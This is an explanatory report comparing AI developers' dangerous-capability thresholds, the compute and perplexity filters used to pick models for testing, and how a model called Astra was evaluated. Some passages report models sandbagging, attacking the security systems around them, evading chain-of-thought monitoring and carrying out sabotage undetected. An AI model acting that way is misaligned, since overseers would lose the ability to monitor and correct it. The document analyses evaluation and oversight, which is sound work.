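OpenAI's High threshold is an effect equivalent to giving every one of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI treats this as an early milestone, by which it wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety work that the next level would need. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI has two indicators for it:

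- A leading indicator, which could give warning beforehand: an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist.
- A lagging indicator, which appears only afterwards: the model causes a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed, implying about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The lagging indicator is precise, but it comes late because the speed must be sustained for "several months". If that means three months, the company would have built about three more generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The leading indicator is meant to prevent this delay, but "superhuman" is much vaguer than "one fifth".

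Anthropic's current threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration. Applied to the same 20-week generation, the two measures would compare like this:

| Pace | Weeks per generation | Generations in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's threshold (twice as fast) | 10 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI's lagging indicator (five times as fast) | 4 | 6.5 |

The difference is larger than it looks, because research includes work that a model can't easily speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If a model did half of the 20 weeks' work instantly and didn't speed up the other half, a generation would take 10 weeks, and the pace would have doubled. To reach OpenAI's figure, the model would have to do 80% of the work instantly. A company could therefore automate all of its programming, cross Anthropic's threshold, and still be far from OpenAI's lagging indicator.

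The comparison in the table is only approximate, since Anthropic measures progress in general and OpenAI measures the time between generations of models. Both measures also leave the cause of a speedup unclear, since a company may have bought more chips or hired more people rather than automated its research with AI. OpenAI's wording rightly requires that the model itself cause the improvement, but checking this requires an estimate of how fast the same company would have moved without the model. Google DeepMind also has thresholds for AI research. In version 3.0 of its framework, one covers progress that is substantially faster than in the past, and another covers a model that can fully automate a research team's work.

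OpenAI used to group self-improvement with autonomous replication and long unsupervised work under the name "model autonomy". It separated them in 2025 because self-improvement seemed a distinct and possibly irremediable risk that needs different tests. For example, a model could be excellent at assisting with research but unable to keep itself running on its own servers.

### Loss of control

In the weapons domains, a person supplies the intent to harm, so testers can focus on what the model can do. In a loss of control, no person supplies that intent, so developers also want to know the model's propensity, or what it tends to do. A model that could hide its actions from its operators but never tries to is much less dangerous than one that tries whenever a task becomes difficult.

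They can't rely on good propensities alone, though. A model's tendencies can vary with its instructions, tools and latest round of training, and testers see only a sample of its behavior. If the model also lacks the ability to evade its operators, misjudging its tendencies is less dangerous.

OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers, based on both a model's skill at long tasks and its skill at deception. Deception here includes evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

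| Tier | Skill at work | Skill at deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly equal to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade many methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
| 3 | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and can work alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

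Propensity is reflected mainly in how much encouragement the model needs. OpenAI is more explicit about it in its research list, which defines both "sandbagging" (deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use) and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity". Neither behavior harms anyone by itself, but both can make other protections unreliable. If a model sandbags, for example, one of OpenAI's options is to assume the highest score the model could plausibly have achieved.

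OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. Its Preparedness Framework describes the threat models for autonomous replication and long-range autonomy as not yet mature. One likely reason for further changes is that each tier in the table combines two skills that may not develop together. It isn't clear, for example, how to classify a model that works at the level of Tier 3 but deceives at the level of Tier 1.

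A model's ability to cause harm can rise while its propensity to do so falls, as Astra shows. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs when OpenAI simulated the original test environment, while Astra never did. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

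Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection "reliably", so evading it only sometimes would presumably not qualify. OpenAI's launch summary doesn't assign Astra a loss-of-control tier. Judging by its behavior, Astra is safer than Sol, but if OpenAI has misjudged Astra's tendencies, the error will be harder to notice than the same error about Sol. A single tier can't reflect both facts. Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds focus on a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control.

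### Does "meaningful assistance" mean anything?

Most of these thresholds contain an undefined word. The objection that OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance could cover almost any share of novices also applies to Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" and to the ability to "significantly help" in Anthropic's version 2.2.

OpenAI's examples don't remove the difficulty. In its governance framework, a model at the lowest CBRN tier "troubleshoots common failure modes" and gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, while a model at the second tier enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact in a transcript and still choose different tiers. In cyber, the Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems. The expert-led assessments that OpenAI described for Astra covered a browser and an operating system. These are among the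 most heavily defended programs in ordinary use, so the finding may well be right, but it still depended on someone's judgment that they were enough.

The person who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold works for the company that developed it. OpenAI bases its decisions on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and a higher rating means more expense and delay for the company. When a threshold is loose enough to permit either rating, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company followed the evidence or its own convenience. The EU's Code of Practice requires risk tiers to be "measurable", which seems to demand more than a holistic judgment.

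Microsoft, as quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds for their flexibility "across different models and contexts" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. That defense is weak by itself, since critics object to the same flexibility. The better argument is that a precise number would measure the wrong thing.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at 80% on a biology exam. One model scores 83% by recalling textbooks but is useless when an experiment fails. Another scores 77% but is very good at working out what went wrong. The company would flag the first model and clear the second, although the second would be more helpful to a novice. A company could also train a model to perform worse on the exam without making it any safer. Tests can also become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, and OpenAI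 built a newer version because it was concerned that the original was contaminated, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training.

METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical test scores. OpenAI has since proposed its own numerical measure for industry-wide limits, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that this measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

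These are good arguments against defining a threshold by a test score, but they don't justify leaving the size of the real-world effect undefined. A company could say, for example, that help is meaningful if it raises the share of novices who complete a certain set of laboratory tasks from 5% to 15%. No single test would settle whether a model had that effect, so reviewers would still need to use judgment, but they would be disagreeing about the same question. One of OpenAI's thresholds, "one fifth of the time, for several months", already describes a real-world outcome rather than a test score.

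Vague thresholds do less harm when a company errs on the side of caution. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This caution helps when evidence is weak, but it can't settle what counts as meaningful, because a company still has to know what it is trying to rule out.

### Thresholds that developers have treated as reached

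Lists of dangerous models also disagree because of the phrase "cannot rule out". A developer may judge that a model has crossed a threshold, or may only treat it as though it had. Between 7 August and 1 September 2026, Astra's developer went from treating it as though it had crossed a threshold to judging that it had.

Astra is still rated High in biology and chemistry, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. The site takes this to mean that Astra can't yet create a new virus or chemical threat entirely on its own. The rating also implies that Astra can't yet enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, since that would be enough for a Critical rating.

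The table lists notable findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. The levels aren't equivalent across companies, and each company rated its own models.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 (version 2.2 of its policy) | Not ruled out, so Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry, High | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
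| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber, High | Treated as reached, for the first time |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber, High | Judged to be at this level |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Judged to be reached, for the first time |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Biology and chemistry, High | At this level, below Critical |

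## Can training compute or a general index show which models need close testing?

Expert testers need a long time to work out whether a model has crossed a threshold such as High or Critical, and developers release too many models for anyone to test them all this way. Lawmakers also have to decide who must test before anyone knows what a given model can do. Testers and lawmakers therefore need a quick way to pick out the models that deserve a close look. They usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

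### Counting the operations

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words that it processes. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters:

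- 10 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations
- 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The second model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which a model counts as having high-impact capabilities. The US state laws set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. To reach it, a model of the same size would need about 167 trillion training tokens, and a model five times as large would need about 33 trillion.

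A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. If it plans to run 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that speed, training will take about 10^25 operations. The main advantage of compute as a filter is that the developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities.

Compute is also related to ability, since among models built in the same way, those trained with more compute predict text better, and their broader abilities have tended to be stronger too. The thresholds also spare small developers, because a university group that spends a few thousand dollars adapting an existing model falls far below both.

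### What the filter misses

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted over 30 above 10^25 floating-point operations by June 2025. In May 2025, it forecast about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be well behind the frontier by then. EU law defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so that standard rises as they improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the European Commission changes it.

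The more serious error is to miss a model that needs close testing because it was trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. This becomes more likely as developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, in a little over two years, and less after that.

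DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows that a strong model can fall well below the EU's compute threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it that rivaled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests.

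Distillation is another way to keep a model under the compute threshold. A developer trains a smaller model on answers from a stronger one, so the smaller model benefits from the compute that someone else used to train the stronger one. The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic training data toward the total, but that includes only the compute used to produce the answers, which is tiny compared with the compute used to train the model that produced them.

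In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Both the EU and California count this computation, but the simple formula omits it when applied only to the original training text. Suppose the developer of the 10-trillion-token model sets it 10 million problems, with 100 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts add up to another 10 trillion tokens. Generating them takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training on them takes about 6, which adds 8 × 10^24 operations. The new total of 1.4 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold, although the simple formula had put the model safely below it.

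Training compute excludes the computation used when a model runs, which also affects what the model can do. A user who lets a model reason for a million tokens instead of a thousand may get an answer that the shorter run could never produce, even though the weights are the same. Running many copies in parallel and keeping the best result can have the same effect.

So training compute is much more useful for choosing which models to test than for deciding which can skip testing. How much the missed models matter depends partly on how quickly an ability spreads. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average on its general capability index. If that still holds, a regulator who waits for a dangerous ability to appear in a large model has about three months before people can download a model with a similar ability, possibly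 from a developer below the compute threshold.

### Designating models and companies

The AI Act lets officials correct some of the compute threshold's mistakes in both directions. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users, among other things. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. But designation is slow because somebody has to notice the model, gather evidence and make a decision, and by then people may have downloaded the weights to thousands of computers.

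The US state laws add a condition about the company. California's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that exceed both the 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. Developers that exceed only the compute threshold must still report serious incidents and publish some information about their models. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for federal legislation would cover developers that train models above 10^25 and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

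Four invented developers show how differently these rules work. The last column assumes that each offers its model in Europe.

| Developer | Largest model | California's heaviest duties | Anthropic's proposal | EU presumption of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, no revenue, $800 million of AI research | 3 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up, no revenue, $1.2 billion of AI research | 3 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
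| AI company, $5 billion of AI revenue | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer, $50 billion of revenue but none from AI, $300 million of AI research | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of the danger comes from what a developer does internally with a series of models, which is a good reason to attach rules to the company. Such rules don't have to start afresh with each model, and large companies can afford the tests. But a pathogen made with a model's help is just as dangerous when the model's developer has little revenue, and a company condition doesn't cover the first start-up in the table. Anthropic's spending test covers the second start-up, which a revenue test would miss until it had something to sell.

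Anthropic doesn't present the 10^25 compute threshold as permanent. It says the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, that an agency should review the criteria at least once a year, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules target the top of the industry.

### An index of general capability

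A capability threshold for general use needs a measure of general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and then finds the values that best explain the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, which is useful when old benchmarks become too easy and no longer separate new models.

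Unlike training compute, a general index reflects gains from better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning, because it measures the model's performance. An outsider can also calculate it for a rival's model or an open one without the developer's help. But the model has to exist first, so the index can be used to trigger tests before release but not preparations before training. Because the index is an average, it would barely change if a developer trained a middling model heavily on virology and few of the benchmarks involved biology. A developer could also train a model to score lower on the index, as on any test.

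### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another general measure on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most new abilities come from pre-training, so developers should compare how well their models predict text that they haven't seen. For each token in the text, the tester notes what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

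log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens, and perplexity itself is *e* raised to that power. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4, its log-perplexity would be 0.80 and its perplexity about 2.2. Very roughly, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.2 equally likely options. Lower is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code. The last column below converts them to the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token. This assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

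| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing "groundbreaking" mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences in score look small given how much the models' abilities changed. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and says he doesn't know what will appear below 0.70. This is tolerable for a filter, because a company could respond to a falling score by testing harder, even if the score doesn't show what to look for.

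Perplexity improves on compute because it reflects better pre-training methods. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers may also be able to forecast it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss (the same quantity as log-perplexity) on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If such forecasts remain reliable, a developer could know a model's approximate perplexity before paying for the full run.

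Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The first is that scores are hard to compare across companies, which use different test texts and training data. Models also split text into tokens differently, and Mint's *Explained* notes that comparisons need the same dataset and the same splitting. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but scores would still depend on the text chosen. OpenAI chose code, and Pachocki says that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on.

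He also accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which depends on how much of the text is inherently unpredictable. If that score were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove 13% of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability as scores fell.

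The most serious acknowledged weakness of perplexity is that it doesn't capture advances made after pre-training, including step-by-step reasoning. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology within that period, in July 2025. A trigger based on perplexity alone would probably have missed the change. A developer could also avoid crossing a perplexity limit by focusing on reinforcement learning, or by leaving the kind of text used for scoring out of pre-training.

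According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

### From a filter to a limit

Pachocki wants to use the measure to decide when developers can go further, as well as which models to test. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

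On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ, to be used alongside other evaluations, and want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

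They didn't say where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that they didn't name anyone to verify compliance or set a consequence for breaking the agreement, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because the test text is the company's private code. These gaps matter more for a limit than for a filter. A developer loses some testing time if a filter wrongly selects its model, but if companies agree to stop at 0.70 and one scores its own model too leniently, the others give up their market position for nothing.

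On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that governments make the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier. Under the pacing principle, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of this wait and has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

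A rule like this needs a general measure even more than a testing duty does. Diario TI describes the wait as applying to a "much more capable" model, so someone has to decide which models qualify. A compute threshold would miss a large gain from a better algorithm, which an AI researcher might be expected to find. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity metric as a step toward a common measure, although the metric would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

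Some critics want a limit that applies regardless of safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Enforcing such a ban would make the same measurement problem harder, because officials would have to recognize such a system before anyone finished building it.

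## How is a model tested against a threshold before release?

A developer usually starts with cheap automated tests and runs slow, expensive ones only if the first results don't settle whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations". Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the High or Critical threshold. The slower tests, called "deep dives", include attempts by experts to get the model to do dangerous work, tests by outside organizations, and laboratory studies. OpenAI also retests an existing model after a change that makes the old results inapplicable, such as letting customers fine-tune the model.

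OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes one such assessment in detail. OpenAI used the same procedure for each risk area and rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

Nobody can directly test whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help, because a successful test would produce a weapon. Testers instead look for the step most likely to stop the novice and measure how well the model handles it. OpenAI's hypothesis is that one of the main bottlenecks is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (the kind that people learn by doing the work). It uses four tests of this for the High threshold:

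| Test | What the model has to do | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem and no false ones | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Explain how to fix an error in a published procedure | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Answer multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to people who have done the work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
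| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds come from the scores of human experts. For three of the tests, OpenAI used roughly the 80th percentile, a score that four in five experts didn't beat. The groups were small, with 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the third. In a group of 12, two or three people largely determine the 80th percentile.

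Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI allowed for refusals. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests, on tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and it may retire them. Without them, Astra would have passed one test and failed one.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get from the model. They use the model's highest settings, the best available scaffolding, and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, testers would also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do that.

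Refusals can determine whether a model passes. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra gave 38 right answers, and OpenAI's adjustment adds 16 that it refused or answered only partly. There are three ways to score this:

- Count refusals as failures: 38 / 60 = 63%
- Leave them out: 38 / 44 = 86%
- Count them as successes: 54 / 60 = 90%

Only the first score is below the 80% threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biology skills for OpenAI, uses the second method. OpenAI uses the third because it gives a cautious upper limit. The third method makes it hard to compare models, because a model's adjusted score can rise when it refuses more often, even without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI says this explains most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores.

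For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained to answer instead of refusing. This version didn't always do better. It scored 0.35 at predicting how changes to a human protein would affect its function, while the ordinary Astra scored 0.40.

OpenAI treats even careful test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a later version of Astra shows why. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes this version, which OpenAI trained further for security work and announced two months after Astra's release. It outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including ones that Astra had attempted without refusing. An outside attacker couldn't have done the same training because OpenAI doesn't publish the weights, but someone who stole them could try.

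### Ruling a threshold out

A rule-out evaluation is a task that any model above the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails hasn't reached the threshold, but one that succeeds may or may not have reached it. Similarly, a driving examiner can rule out an applicant who doesn't recognize a stop sign, but recognizing one doesn't show that the applicant can reverse a truck.

OpenAI used four tests of biological design in this way to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Three of them use unpublished experimental data, so the model can't have been trained on the answers.

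| Test | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra, better of two versions where OpenAI ran both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid | How well altered shells of a virus will package | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein | How single changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
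| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in an experiment with viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 (lower is better) | – | 12.58 |

Astra reached none of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. That conclusion depends on the four tasks being necessary for the danger. OpenAI calls the tasks proxies and the thresholds preliminary, and it set the thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tasks concern design, so none tests the other route to Critical, in which the model runs the whole production cycle itself.

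A failure can also be misleading. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, the model was given five candidate proteins and had to identify which ones bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't told this. Astra scored 0%, down from 7.6% for Sol. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra answered, perhaps by choosing several or none, more than a lack of knowledge.

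### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers give a model 20 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would make 20 failures only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or 13.9%

The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as 13.9%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 further attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However many attempts the testers make, a clean result leaves open a rate that would give an attacker the same 95% chance in the same number of attempts, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe from such an attacker.

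| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

This matters most where each attempt takes little time and few resources, and the attacker can easily recognize success. In hacking, a program can often check within seconds whether an attack worked and start again if it didn't. In a biology laboratory, one attempt may take weeks and use up materials that are hard to replace.

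The calculation also assumes that attempts don't all fail for the same reason. If testers use one bad prompt 300 times, they learn roughly as much as they would from a few attempts. A better design is to vary the prompts, tools and tasks, although testers then have to decide whether they can infer anything about the other tasks from a success on one.

### Expert tests of Astra's hacking ability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. At the time, it had only a few days of internal results and expert assessments. By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra could attack many well-defended systems without human help, which is the capability the Critical threshold requires.

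The public benchmark ExploitBench could no longer settle the question. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling and using a different published flaw.

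OpenAI therefore collected 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the target much more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. While working on these tasks, it also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack, which can't be explained by memory of published flaws.

The benchmarks still gave the model a lot of help, such as a description of the flaw. To match the threshold more closely, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, a target's source code and standard research tools, and left it to work alone. It could use the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could stop the model for safety and check its results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends, which a human researcher would normally do.

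- **A hardened browser:** After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the real version, which took another 12 hours.
- **A hardened operating system:** Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and gained full control of the system from an ordinary user account.

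The follow-up request in the browser test gave Astra a small amount of human direction, since Astra hadn't decided on its own to move to the public release. But the experts gave it no technical help with the harder version. These two results are the most direct evidence for the Critical rating. They also show how much the setup matters, because the browser attempt would have been recorded as a failure if the test had stopped after a day.

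### What outsiders confirmed

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases through previously unreported flaws. One attack would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system.

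But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, called Elite. If those seven were a random sample of similar targets, and Astra had one attempt at each, zero successes would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. Irregular also ran its tests without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI's experts allowed web access. Irregular confirmed a large increase in ability and the discovery of serious new flaws, but it didn't reproduce the success against hardened systems, which the Critical rating depends on most.

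Some tests use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a long, multi-step operation. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, up from six for Sol. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. The number of scenarios in which a model succeeds at least once is more relevant for an attacker who can retry. In a later exercise reported by Help Net Security, the industrial security company Dragos put one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant network with almost no instructions. The model distinguished the plant's equipment from ordinary computers and found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage the plant's protective relays.

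The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested something else: whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Its tests had two main findings:

- Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning if they would take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.
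- Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. It didn't test whether Astra does so, and it ran out of time to test the model as an agent. In the system card, the institute's results support a warning about oversight but neither confirm nor contradict the Critical cyber rating.

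Software makers provided another kind of check. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 Firefox flaws that were new to Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla rated them high severity and has released fixes for many. This is strong evidence that the flaws were real, because Mozilla could examine its own code. It is weaker evidence about Astra's autonomy, because the researchers used a more specialized model and the report doesn't say how much they guided it.

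Other developers also use outside testers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model found 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws. As with ExploitBench, the model may have remembered some of the flaws from its training data, unless they became public after that data ended.

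### Do high biology scores mean that novices get help?

The High threshold concerns what a person can do with a model, which a biology exam can't measure because it tests the model alone. The most direct test is to give some novices a model and others only the usual tools, then compare how many in each group succeed in a laboratory.

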